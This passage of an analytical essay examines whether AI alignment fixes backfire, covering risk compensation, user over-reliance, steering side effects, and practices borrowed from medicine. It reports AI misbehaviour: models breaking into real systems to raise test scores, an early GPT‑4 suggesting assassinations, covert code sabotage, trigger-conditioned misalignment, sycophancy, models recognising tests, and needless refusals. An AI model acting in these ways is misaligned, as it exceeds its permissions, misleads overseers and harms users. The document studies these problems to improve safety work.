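2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. If we make AI safer, we should expect it to be more powerful when it first fails.
4. We shouldn't do something that we expect to make things worse.

Together, these claims imply that we shouldn't make AI safer. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle, since each step is plausible but most people will find the conclusion hard to accept. They consider three kinds of reply.

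Optimists reject the first premise because they think safety can improve faster than danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that every safeguard depends on fallible people and equipment, and that safety gets harder to improve as it nears perfection. Using AI to improve safety might not solve this, because protection and danger would both fluctuate, and a single period when danger exceeded protection could be disastrous.

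The strength of that answer depends on how fast the damage grows. Suppose that without safety work, AI is certain to fail early and do 10 units of harm. If a later failure would do 1,000 units, safety work is worthwhile only if it brings the chance of that failure below 1%. If a later failure would do 15, the chance only has to be below two-thirds. Cappelen and colleagues' argument requires the damage to rise very steeply. They give reasons to think it might, but no measurements.

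Holists object to judging safety by the first failure alone. We might learn from the first failure, or the benefits of AI before a catastrophe might outweigh the catastrophe. Even if a catastrophe is coming anyway, it might be worth preventing smaller disasters on the way. Cappelen and colleagues illustrate the last point with a terrorist who plans to destroy a village, then a town, then a city. If we can save only the village, we should, even though the first attack will then be the larger one on the town.

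They answer that safe-looking AI might attract more money and so bring the final catastrophe forward. But if an earlier catastrophe is worse because people have less time to live, then safety work that delays catastrophe has a benefit that the second premise leaves out. A failure thirty years from now could do more damage than one next year and still leave people better off overall.

Mitigators accept that AI will fail but want to limit the damage, as a net would if the climber fell. Cappelen and colleagues expect such measures to face the same practical limits as prevention. But they concede that handles fixed to the rock "could be a great idea", because they would help the climber get higher and also let her slow her fall. Some alignment fixes are more like handles than chalk. For example, a monitor that can shut down an AI agent may prevent some failures and cut others short.

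The comparison is weakest in assuming that an early failure ends the activity. A climber with a broken ankle stops climbing, but AI companies might repair the damage and carry on. Withholding safety measures would then allow the early failure without preventing the later one. Failures do sometimes slow companies down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in July 2026 that the company had to pause its own model training after an AI system broke into Hugging Face while trying to raise its score on a cybersecurity test. That gives some support to the idea that small accidents prevent larger ones, but pausing is much less than stopping altogether.

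Readers who discussed Cappelen and colleagues' paper online raised two further objections. First, many safety advocates mainly want to halt development, which is like telling the climber to come down, and the argument doesn't count against that. Second, companies are rushing ahead without any promising way to align powerful AI. If so, the climber will go just as high without chalk, and the third premise is false.

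### Did human feedback make wider release possible?

Deciding between these views requires evidence about what developers do when their models become safer. As a possible example, Trammell suggests that RLHF, which trains models on people's ratings, made models more reliable and so may have made companies comfortable releasing more capable ones.

There is some evidence that it does. In November 2021 OpenAI removed the waiting list for developers who wanted to use GPT‑3, saying that progress on safety had made wider access possible. An early version of GPT‑4 also shows why a company might not want to release a model without training to make it less harmful. Guest and colleagues describe how OpenAI first trained that version to be as helpful as possible, and how, when a tester posed as an extremist who wanted to slow AI progress, it suggested assassinating leading AI researchers and named some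 of them. OpenAI then used another round of RLHF to make the model less harmful, and nobody suggests that the company ever planned to release the earlier version.

In 2023, Microsoft released a Bing chatbot that behaved badly in public. Guest and colleagues think Microsoft could have used RLHF to make it less blatantly misaligned. If so, at least one large company was willing to release a model widely without using the best available alignment methods. A company under pressure from rivals might likewise have released GPT‑4 with weaker safeguards instead of withholding it.

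RLHF also made models more useful, which can lead to more capable AI in a different way. Guest and colleagues point out that people will pay more for a useful model, that its developer can spend the income on training more powerful ones, and that its success can attract rivals. This isn't risk compensation, because better products would have this effect even if nobody felt safer. It could still offset some of the safety benefit if the more powerful models do more harm.

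No one has observed the same companies without RLHF, so we can't say how much of the growth in AI use came from RLHF's effect on safety. Estimates of the overall effect of AI safety efforts are also guesses. *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* gives a "maybe 60%" chance that these efforts have done more good than harm so far, with very little confidence in the number.

### Anthropic's delay as a test

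A decision by Anthropic in late 2026 is more direct evidence of how far safety concerns restrain a leading developer. On 30 November, chief executive Dario Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the delay. The company also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that make models more capable to projects such as alignment.

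The delay shows that safety concerns can hold back capability at Anthropic, which would otherwise have started training in November. In the announcement, which StanislavKrym quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Six weeks may still do little for safety. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) calls the announcement a step in the right direction but argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. In Gan's model, if companies halve the share of computing power they use for research, the 18-month period grows only to about 22 months, because total computing power keeps rising.

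Anthropic also promised that, for 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested this idea in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress and found that a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days. They explain that research continues during each wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. The total delay is longer than 14 days, presumably because the rule applies again to each new model.

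The training delay was short, which helps limit how much risk compensation the decision could involve. If a better alignment method had satisfied Anthropic in November, the company would have started training six weeks earlier, so part of the method's benefit would have gone into faster progress. But Lifland thinks many years of slowdown are necessary, so losing six weeks would probably cancel only a small part of a substantial improvement in alignment.

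This reasoning covers one delay at one company, and people who value six weeks as highly as Amodei does would consider the loss greater. Restraint elsewhere may be harder to see, since outsiders seldom learn about a model that a company decided not to build. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic is progressing at about twice its historical rate, though METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. That pace makes strong restraint look unlikely, but a company could be moving quickly and still be holding back.

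Companies may also become more cautious. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, welcomed an earlier slowdown at Anthropic but told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed predictable, verifiable pacing instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down". Such a fixed safety standard would make risk compensation easier to see. If every company waited until its estimated risk fell below a set limit and then started training immediately, each safety improvement would shorten the wait. Companies would then behave like the drivers in Wilde's theory, who always return to the same level of risk. Even so, the risk might be far higher without a limit.

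### Users who check less

Users might respond to safer AI in two ways. Software engineers with a reliable AI agent might keep using it for the same work but check less of what it does, or they might give it more dangerous work, such as changing the customer database. Checking less saves effort, and the agent's better performance may make up for the mistakes that people miss. Giving the agent more dangerous work exposes something new to harm, and it is closer to what road-safety researchers mean by risk compensation, such as a driver speeding up.

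The evidence that people check less is fairly strong. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a 2022 experiment, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua asked 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications each. Some had help from a high-quality AI, some from a lower-quality one and some from none. Recruiters with the better AI were less accurate than those with the worse one. They spent less time on each application and were more likely to accept the AI's recommendation automatically. The effect came mainly from more experienced recruiters.

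The recruiters therefore made worse decisions with the better AI, which would be a backfire if we treated the improvement in the AI as the fix. But they did the same job with less effort and took on no extra danger. The AI's accuracy also isn't a safeguard in the usual sense, so the experiment doesn't show how people would react to a filter or a monitor.

Drivers pay less attention as they get used to partial automation, in which a car steers and controls its speed but needs a driver to supervise. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group, reported in 2020 on 20 volunteers who drove cars with different levels of automation for a month. Those whose cars kept themselves in the centre of the lane were more than twice as likely to show signs of inattention at the end of the month as at the beginning. Once they were used to the system, they were more than 12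 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually.

Lower effort isn't always harmful. In 2026 Shaw and Nave described three experiments in which 1,372 people answered reasoning questions, many with the option of consulting an AI. In the first experiment, access to the AI raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when its answer was right and lowered it by 15 points when its answer was wrong. If those effects didn't depend on how often the AI was right, people would do better with it as long as it was right more than about 38% of the time. But using the AI also made people more confident, even when it had misled them, so they were less likely to notice that anything had gone wrong.

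In February 2026 Anthropic reported data from real-world use of its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40%. This looks like the behaviour of the engineers who stop reading an agent's changes, but experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have replaced routine approval with watching for trouble, which could be a better use of their time. The people who keep using the agent may also differ from those who give up, so the comparison doesn't show that experience changed anyone's behaviour.

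### Users who take more risk

Some evidence suggests that drivers also take more risk when driving is partly automated. In another IIHS study, published in 2021, 40 drivers in the Boston area used cars with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle in front. Some of the cars could also steer themselves within a lane. Drivers were 24% more likely to break the speed limit on motorways with these systems switched on, and when they sped, they went further over the limit.

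The institute estimated that the extra speed alone would raise the risk of a fatal crash by about 10%. That estimate left out possible benefits, such as a longer distance from the car ahead, so it doesn't measure how much of the system's safety benefit the speeding cancels. Drivers choose when to switch the system on, and they may do so on clear roads where they would have driven fast anyway. Or they may set the cruise control a little above the limit and leave it there. Either could explain some of the speeding, even if the system made no one feel safer.

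For AI agents, an equivalent study would give people the same agent with and without a safeguard and record which tasks they handed over. None of the experiments above did this. Hedlund's conditions make risk compensation plausible here, but evidence that people check less does not show that they take more risk.

### When warnings change what people trust

Warnings are safeguards too, and people may draw conclusions from their absence. In 2020 Pennycook and colleagues asked people which news headlines they would share on social media. When no headlines carried warnings, people were willing to share 29.8% of the false ones. When some of the false headlines carried a warning, people were willing to share 16.1% of those and 36.2% of the false headlines without one. Pennycook and colleagues call this increase for headlines without a warning the implied-truth effect, because people seemed to assume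 that those headlines had passed a check.

The offset depends on the proportion of false headlines that carry a warning label. The label prevented 13.7 shares for every 100 chances to share a labelled headline, and caused 6.4 for every 100 chances to share an unlabelled one. If half of the false headlines have labels, the offset is about 0.5. If fewer than about a third have them, the labels increase the sharing of false headlines overall. This assumes that labels raise people's trust in unlabelled headlines by the same amount however many labels there are, but rare labels would probably raise it less.

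The effect disappeared when the researchers also marked some true headlines as true. People then shared 13.7% of the labelled false headlines and 26.9% of the unlabelled ones, both below the original 29.8%. A chatbot that warned users about only some of its doubtful answers might make them trust its unmarked answers too much. This result suggests that marking the answers it has checked could help.

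A general disclaimer avoids implying that some answers are safe, but it may not help people tell good advice from bad. In a 2025 experiment, Bo, Wan and Anderson asked 400 people either to answer logic questions from a law-school entrance test or to estimate quantities in pictures. Participants answered each question, saw an AI's advice, and answered again. Some saw a disclaimer about relying on the advice, while others saw the uncertain parts highlighted or had to work out the answer from the AI's reasoning. These measures made people less likely to follow bad advice, but generally didn't make them better at distinguishing it from good advice. Similarly, the training that made models resist flattery also made them resist good evidence.

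In a 2025 experiment with 308 people, Kim and colleagues found that adding an explanation to an AI's answer made people rely on the answer more, whether it was right or wrong. But people relied less on wrong answers when the AI also provided sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Both cues were more selective than a general disclaimer and gave users something specific to check.

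## How often do alignment fixes create offsetting problems?

Almost every alignment fix probably makes some other behaviour at least slightly worse. Nobody yet knows how many fixes do serious harm or how many backfire. To find out, researchers would need to test many fixes for side effects, count the ones that cause no trouble, and measure how much harm each fix prevents.

### Four different rates

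Suppose developers apply 100 fixes. Eighty of them each prevent 100 harms and cause 1. Another 19 each prevent 100 and cause 50. The last prevents 10 and causes 1,000. "How often do fixes cause problems?" then has at least four correct answers:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How many fixes have any side effect? | All 100 |
| How many have a serious one (here, 50 harms or more)? | 20 |
| How large is the offset for all 100 together? | 0.2 |
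| How many backfire? | 1 |

The one backfire causes about half of all the harm, so a low backfire rate isn't necessarily reassuring.

Researchers can start to answer the first question for some kinds of fix. To answer the second, they also have to decide what counts as serious. The third and fourth require a common unit for harms and benefits, and some idea of how often each situation arises in real use. All four require a denominator, either the number of fixes tried or the number of harms prevented, which a list of failures doesn't provide.

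### Sixty fixes and their side effects

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) studied steering in *SteeringSafety*, a benchmark also known as SteeringControl. Steering alters a model's internal activity while it runs, without changing its weights. For example, researchers can compare a model's activity on biased and unbiased answers, then add or subtract that difference.

The researchers tried five steering methods on three small open models with about 2 to 8 billion weights. They aimed to reduce two kinds of hallucination (false claims) and two kinds of bias. They also removed the models' habit of refusing harmful requests, to see how easily an attacker could do so. They then used 18 datasets to check each steered model for changes in other behaviours, such as sycophancy, reasoning and moral judgement.

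Of 990 results for behaviours that the steering was not aimed at, 515 got worse, 343 got better and 132 did not change. These include results from the removal of refusals, which is an attack rather than a fix. The study's design implies that the attack accounts for 210 of the 990 (14 usable combinations of method and model, each with 15 other tests), which leaves 780 results for 60 real fixes. The fixes worsened at least 305 of these, if the attack worsened all 210 of its own results, and at most 515, if it worsened none. That is between 39% and 66% of the fixes' results, so the average fix worsened between five and nine of the 13 or so other behaviours tested.

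Many of these changes may not matter. Five of the tests had only 110 prompts each, so one different answer could move a score by 0.9 percentage points. A researcher who adds more tests will also find side effects from more fixes. The share of fixes with any side effect is the easiest of the four rates to estimate but the least useful to a developer.

The sizes of the changes are more informative. The table shows typical side effects in percentage points, using an average that gives extra weight to large changes:

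| Other behaviour tested | Hallucination fixes: harm | Hallucination fixes: benefit | Bias fixes: harm | Bias fixes: benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Hallucination | – | – | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Bias | 2.6 | 1.2 | – | – |
| Social behaviour, such as sycophancy | 3.4 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| Reasoning | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Honesty and factual accuracy | 2.4 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
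| Moral judgement | 6.5 | 2.2 | 3.3 | 0.9 |

Harm exceeded benefit in every row, though sometimes only slightly. Siu and colleagues calculate that harmful changes made up 84.3% of all side effects. They square each change, so one 10-point fall counts as much as a hundred 1-point gains. The attack, which removes refusals, produced 72% of the total. Without it, the harmful share is about 79%.

These averages leave out political views, where no direction counts as better. Steering against hallucination moved those views by as much as 25% to the right or 28% to the left, depending on the model.

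In six of 30 combinations of method, model and broad target, the fault the fix was meant to reduce got worse on average. Five of the six involved Gemma, the smallest model. A developer would probably notice such a failure and drop the fix, since the obvious first test is whether the targeted fault has decreased.

The benchmark also reports a ratio of effectiveness to side effects, but this ratio doesn't show how much of a fix's benefit is offset. Suppose a fix raises a score from 80% to 84%, and its average side effect is also 4 points. The benchmark counts the improvement as 20%, because it closes a fifth of the gap to a perfect score, so the ratio is 5. The benchmark also counts unintended improvements as side effects. And none of its scores measure how much a 4-point change would harm users.

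The rate also depends on how carefully someone applies a fix. The researchers normally rejected steering that changed the model's answers to ordinary requests too much. Without this rule, side effects often more than doubled for some targets. Steering only when a prompt seemed relevant usually reduced them, though it worked poorly for bias.

These results may not hold for larger models, longer answers or other kinds of fix. The fine-tuning experiment on sycophancy in four open models covers far fewer cases. In nine of the 12 cases where the training worked, it also weakened the model's response to evidence. But the researchers were looking for a side effect they already suspected, and all the cases come from the same four models, so the result can't show how often fine-tuning in general does damage.

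### What system cards leave out

Developers publish system cards, which describe how they tested a model before release. A card can include regressions, where a new version does worse than the last on some test. Counting these reported regressions would not measure how often fixes go wrong in commercial models.

A new version of a model usually combines many fixes with new data and greater abilities. Suppose it refuses 4% of harmless requests, up from 2%. The cause may be new safety training, a change in the pretraining data, or a harder set of test questions. To isolate the effect of the safety training, the developer would have to build the same version without it.

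Training mistakes can also cause faults. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 report, lists several mistakes that Anthropic disclosed, including training directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run. A fault from such a mistake would look like any other regression, even though no fix had caused it.

Chance also produces regressions. If a developer runs 200 independent tests on two equally good versions, about five will show a statistically significant decline at the usual 5% threshold. A card that reports more tests may therefore list more regressions even if the model is no worse.

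Even an accurate list of faults doesn't show how much harm they will do. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this to poor operational security and two alignment faults: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Earlier system cards had described both faults, but readers could know about them without foreseeing that they would contribute to break-ins once a test environment was accidentally connected to the internet.

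### Biases in both directions

Published cases probably exaggerate how often fixes do noticeable harm. A chatbot that flatters millions of people gets more news coverage than an update that works without trouble. Researchers also tend to study fixes that they suspect of causing problems. But someone proposing a new fix has an incentive to make it look good, and may choose tests that it is likely to pass.

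Outsiders rarely learn about fixes that developers abandon before release. Suppose a company tries 50 fixes, of which 15 would backfire. Its tests catch 12 of those, and it releases the other 38 fixes. Three of the released fixes (8%) backfire, whereas 30% of the original 50 would have. Users care more about the 8% figure, but a company needs the 30% figure to decide how much to spend on testing.

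Counts of offsetting problems are too low when tests miss some of the harms. For example, the model in *Conditional misalignment* misbehaved only when questions mentioned fish or the sea, and it scored as well as the original GPT‑4o on a standard truthfulness test. An average can also hide differences between questions. Dubiński and colleagues found that misbehaviour on some questions was worst at intermediate shares of insecure code, even though the overall rate rose steadily with the share.

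Repeating the same test many times doesn't solve this problem. According to *The perilous state of frontier AI*, one fix reduced a misbehaviour to zero in 50,000 simulations, but a follow-up in 2026 found the same models covertly altering code and assisting fraud in new settings. The simulation result is strong evidence about the tested scenario but very weak evidence about any other. The follow-up doesn't show that the fix caused the new misbehaviour, so this case counts as a gap in protection rather than an offset.

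Anthropic's search for break-ins shows how much a rate can depend on where people look. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a first scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. Three in 141,000 is about 2 per 100,000, while four in 481 million is less than 1 per 100 million. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower, mainly because the wider search included so many transcripts that were unlikely to contain a break-in. These incidents were not side effects of fixes, but anyone counting side effects in real use would also have to choose a denominator.

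### Did safeguards keep the harm low?

The size of an offset also depends on how many harms the fix prevented. Suppose a fix causes 10 harms. If the model would have done 100 harms without the fix and does none of them with it, the offset is 0.1. If the model would have done only 5, the offset is 2 and the fix backfires. An observer who sees the fixed model doing little harm can't tell which case applies.

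Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its argument about catastrophic risk on both what its models can do and how well they are aligned and safeguarded. It argues that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit much of the harm if such misalignment occurred. If all three claims are true, the absence of a catastrophe doesn't show how much each factor helped prevent one.

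In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of the evaluation group METR assessed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk had been low as of July, but thought this was mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

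If they are right, low harm so far is weak evidence that alignment fixes prevent catastrophes. The fixes may still be useful, since they may not yet have been tested by a capable enough model, and the review doesn't cover everyday benefits such as fewer dangerous answers. But as models improve, their limited ability will offer less protection.

The reviewers' access was limited too. They relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it removed nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Examples that appeared only in the internal version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outsider with only the public report would probably have overestimated the safeguards.

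Greater access helps, but readers may still be unable to check the result. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but the public has to take much of the reasoning on trust.

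More transparency wouldn't settle everything either, because the tests themselves are uncertain. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's assessment of whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. Its main disagreement was over how sensitive the alignment tests were, since a model may recognise that it is being tested. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether AI might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught models to do well on alignment tests.

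### The best available answer

Nearly all steering fixes probably have some measurable side effect. The same is likely true of fine-tuning, because a model's behaviours share the same weights, but the evidence is thinner. This conclusion does not extend to filters, which do not change the weights.

Serious side effects of alignment fixes are common enough that developers should expect some, as the cases of flattery, coldness and resistance to evidence show. There is no good estimate of the share of fixes that cause them. Only a few experiments show how much of a fix's benefit the side effects cancel, and even there the answer depends on how people weigh the harms, as with the instruction that made chatbots accurate but cold.

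Most released fixes probably don't backfire, since developers can usually tell whether the target has improved, and the side effects of steering averaged only a few percentage points. This is a judgement, because the evidence is too weak to distinguish a backfire rate of 2% from one of 20%. A fix aimed at a rare catastrophe could also backfire without anyone noticing for years.

Hospital harm rates can't narrow that range because they are shares of hospital stays. The AI equivalent would be the share of conversations that a fix made worse, not the share of fixes that do harm. The study of safety problems in new drugs is a closer comparison because it counted treatments. But those drugs had already passed trials that screened out many dangerous ones, and regulators then monitored them for years. AI fixes go through different tests, and developers may replace the model within months.

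Road-safety estimates measure how drivers respond to a device such as a seat belt, usually with deaths as the outcome. An engineer may respond quite differently to a monitor on an AI agent, so an offset of 0.3 for a safer car would not show whether the offset for an alignment fix is 0.03 or 3.

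## Which warning signs and practices could AI developers borrow?

Medicine and safety engineering have practices for catching harmful remedies, and AI developers could use most of them. Some should work better on models than on patients, because a developer can test copies of the same model with and without a fix. But nobody has yet shown that any of these practices makes alignment fixes safer, and a few have little evidence even in the fields they come from.

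### Six warning signs

Past failures in medicine, road safety and engineering suggest six signs that a fix may be doing harm. The tests in the last column are suggestions, not established methods.

| Warning sign | Origin | AI counterpart | Possible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The surrogate measure improves but the outcome does not | Heart drugs that suppressed extra beats and killed patients | A model refuses more test requests, but people misuse it as often as before | Compare test scores with harm found in real conversations |
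| A new complaint follows a fix | A nausea drug's side effects, treated as Parkinson's disease | Users report needless refusals after safety training | Put the same requests to the version from before the fix |
| The fix needs ever stronger doses | Borrowing to cover a cash shortage | Engineers keep adding rules to a system prompt | Remove half the rules from a copy and count the errors |
| The fault returns when the fix is withdrawn | Patients who relapse after stopping a drug | A model flatters users once a line leaves its prompt | Remove the fix from a copy and repeat the tests |
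| Harm moves to people or settings nobody measures | Concern that seat belts endanger pedestrians | A model behaves better in chat and worse as an agent | Test other roles, languages and groups of users |
| Staff work around the safeguard | Workers who prop open locked doors | Engineers dismiss a monitor's warnings unread | Record overrides and the time spent on each warning |

Each sign can also appear when a fix is working. Diabetes gets worse when a patient stops taking insulin, and a developer may need stronger filters because attackers have become more skilled. Suppose 10 in every 100 fixes do serious harm, and a sign appears after 8 of those 10 but also after 18 of the other 90. Then only 8 of the 26 fixes that show the sign (31%) do serious harm. A developer who withdrew all 26 would lose 18 fixes that do no serious harm, so a sign is a reason to test the fix rather than remove it.

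A new complaint is probably the easiest warning sign to check. If the model version from before the latest fix also refuses the user's request, that fix did not cause the refusal.

### Trials and who can stop them

Drug companies test a new drug in phases. In phase 1, they usually give it to a few dozen people, mainly to find a safe dose. In phase 2, they give it to up to a few hundred patients to see whether it seems to work. In phase 3, they typically assign hundreds or thousands of patients at random to the drug or a comparison treatment. Many drugs fail in this last phase. According to the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an industry group, only about 58% of phase 3 programmes between 2011 and 2020 led to an application for approval, though some of the rest ended for commercial reasons.

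Large trials often have stopping rules, which state in advance what result would end the trial early. These rules have to allow for chance. If researchers test a useless drug once at the usual 5% threshold, they have a 5% chance of a false alarm. If they check the data five times as it accumulates and stop at the first significant result, the chance rises to about 14%, so they need a stricter threshold for each check.

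AI developers already test some updates in stages, but they sometimes release one despite early doubts, as OpenAI did with the GPT‑4o update that made the model too flattering. For software in regulated fields such as clinical research, *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends limited rollouts with stopping criteria set in advance. Such criteria are most useful when early results look good, because the company has committed to them before it has a reason to ignore warning signs.

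Developers also choose between many versions of a fix, which makes the one they pick look better than it is. If engineers try 20 equally useless versions, and chance typically moves each score by about 1 point, the best of the 20 will look almost 2 points better than no fix. Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, measured this effect in small prediction models, including some for clinical use. The simplest policy was to accept any update that raised the score on the data used to choose it. Between 12.5% and 25.6% of the updates accepted this way were no better than the old model on new data, depending on the collection of datasets. Among accepted updates that had gained half a point or less, 38% to 64% were no better.

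Sunaryono's alternative is to test an update on data that wasn't used to choose it, and to accept the update only if a cautious estimate of the gain exceeds a set minimum. At most 1.7% of the updates accepted under this rule brought no improvement. Chatbots are much harder to score than these models, so the figures may not apply to them. But the error can affect any developer who picks the fix with the best score and then reports that same score.

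Someone also has to apply the stopping rule. Many large drug trials have a monitoring board of outside doctors and statisticians, who see the results for each group while the company and the researchers usually do not. Such a board recommended stopping encainide and flecainide in the arrhythmia trial. It is hard to show that boards save lives in general, because nobody assigns them to trials at random. Stopping early can also exaggerate a drug's benefit, because a trial is most likely to look like a success when chance has favoured the drug. In 2010 Bassler and colleagues compared 91 trials stopped early for benefit with 424 similar trials that were not, and found considerably larger effects in the trials stopped early.

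The closest equivalents to a monitoring board in AI oversee whole models rather than trials of single fixes. In 2024 OpenAI gave a committee of its board the power to delay a release over safety concerns. METR has reviewed Anthropic as an outsider but could only give its opinion. A developer could borrow the most useful part of a monitoring board without setting one up by having a separate team run the final tests and apply the stopping rule. The engineers who built the fix would not see the results until that team had decided.

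### Reports of harm after release

Trials miss rare harms, so regulators also collect reports after approval. In the United States, doctors, patients and manufacturers report possible vaccine injuries to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) explains that officials look for problems that appear more often than expected and then investigate them. These reports helped researchers discover that covid‑19 vaccines could cause myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. According to *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025), the discovery led to a warning and new dosage advice for boys aged 12 to 17.

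Most harms are never reported to such a system. A 2006 review of 37 studies by Hazell and Shakir found that the median study had 94% of adverse drug reactions going unreported. The middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%, so six reports might mean that about 33 reactions occurred, or 300. Reports also tend to increase when a drug is in the news, which can make a problem seem to be growing when it isn't.

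AI developers collect ratings and complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no public reporting system in mainstream use that gathers people's experiences of one AI product, looks for patterns and acts on them. The best-known incident databases mostly hold news stories. Social media alerted OpenAI that a version of GPT‑4o was flattering users, but that fault seemed to affect everyone and produced funny screenshots. If a fix made answers worse for a few hundred people with a rare disease, their posts would probably not go viral.

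Flattery is also hard to catch through user reports because the people it harms may enjoy it. A man whose chatbot praises his plan to stop taking his medicine may see no reason to complain, but his sister might report it. Dai and colleagues would therefore accept reports from users' families as well.

AI developers have a large advantage over drug regulators because they often hold a record of the conversations. Anthropic's Clio tool groups conversations by what people use the model for. A developer can also check a random sample of conversations for a suspected fault and estimate its rate without waiting for complaints. The record doesn't show what users did afterwards, so developers still need people to report problems.

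*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) lists the choices that designers of a reporting system must make: which events count, what information to collect, who must or may report, and who receives the reports. To learn about fixes, developers need reports that include the exact version of the model and its instructions. Otherwise nobody can tell whether complaints began before or after a fix.

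### Balancing measures

A balancing measure shows whether improving one thing has made another worse. A hospital that tries to send patients home sooner, for example, should also count how many have to come back.

An American standard for treating pneumonia shows what can happen without a balancing measure. It rated hospitals by how many patients received antibiotics within four hours of arriving. Kanwar and colleagues reported in 2007 that this share rose from 54% to 66% over two years at one hospital. But doctors had also begun to diagnose pneumonia too readily. Among patients admitted with that diagnosis, the share who had the disease fell from 76% to 59%. The four-hour score alone would have shown only success. Cases like this are good evidence that balancing measures reveal harm, but not that hospitals using them have healthier patients.

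The right balancing measure depends on where harm is likely to occur. Weidinger and colleagues describe how European officials expanded the idea of car safety to cover pedestrians and cyclists as well as the people inside.

AI developers already use some balancing measures, such as Anthropic's tests for needless refusals. For sycophancy, the obvious measure is whether a model still responds to good evidence. Shapira and colleagues tried several simple remedies and found that when a model adopted fewer suggestions from users, it also adopted fewer from reliable sources. The correlation between the two drops was 0.87 for commercial models and 0.90 for open ones.

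It is better to choose a few likely harms to test for in advance, because when developers test everything, some results will look worse by chance. Surprises elsewhere can be treated as reasons for another test. Some of the chosen harms will involve how people interact with AI, which tests seldom cover. Weidinger and colleagues cite a finding that, by December 2023, less than 6% of generative AI evaluations accounted for such interaction.

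### Removing fixes one at a time

Treatments accumulate unless someone stops them. In deprescribing, a doctor looks for a drug that may no longer be worth its risks, then stops it or slowly lowers the dose while watching for symptoms to return. Stopping or reducing one drug at a time makes it easier to tell which change caused which effect.

Patients are often willing to stop taking a drug. In a Canadian trial of 489 older people (Martin and colleagues, 2018), pharmacists sent some patients and their doctors information about the risks of a drug the patient was taking. Within six months, 43% of these patients had stopped the drug, compared with 12% of the others. The evidence that stopping helps people live longer is less clear. A 2016 review by Page and colleagues found lower death rates after deprescribing in non-randomised studies but no clear difference in randomised ones.

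Some patients turn out to still need their drugs. In 2021 Lewis and colleagues reported a British trial of people who felt well enough to consider stopping their long-term antidepressants. Depression returned within a year in 56% of those who switched to a placebo and in 39% of those who continued.

AI researchers already use ablation, which means removing parts of a system to see what each one does. Testing old fixes this way would be useful, particularly when a developer moves to a new model that may not have the original fault. An engineer can take a line out of a system prompt in minutes, but a fix in the model's weights is much harder to remove because the developer has to return to a version saved before the fix and repeat all the later training without it.

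Testing fixes by removing them one at a time can mislead if two fixes do the same job. Suppose a filter and a system prompt both stop a chatbot from revealing people's home addresses. Removing either one alone changes nothing, so an engineer might decide that both are useless and delete them. Retesting the remaining fixes after each deletion avoids this mistake. Testing every combination is rarely practical, since ten fixes can be combined in 1,024 ways.

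### Reviewing failures and looking for them in advance

At a morbidity and mortality conference, doctors discuss cases in which patients died or were harmed. They reconstruct what happened and ask what could have prevented it, aiming to change how they work rather than to blame someone. Surgeons have long held such meetings, but few good studies have examined whether they make patients safer.

*AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to AI tools. Staff save the input, the output and, if possible, the model version. Reviewers then identify the trigger, the mechanism, the effect and a corrective action, and make one person responsible for carrying out that action.

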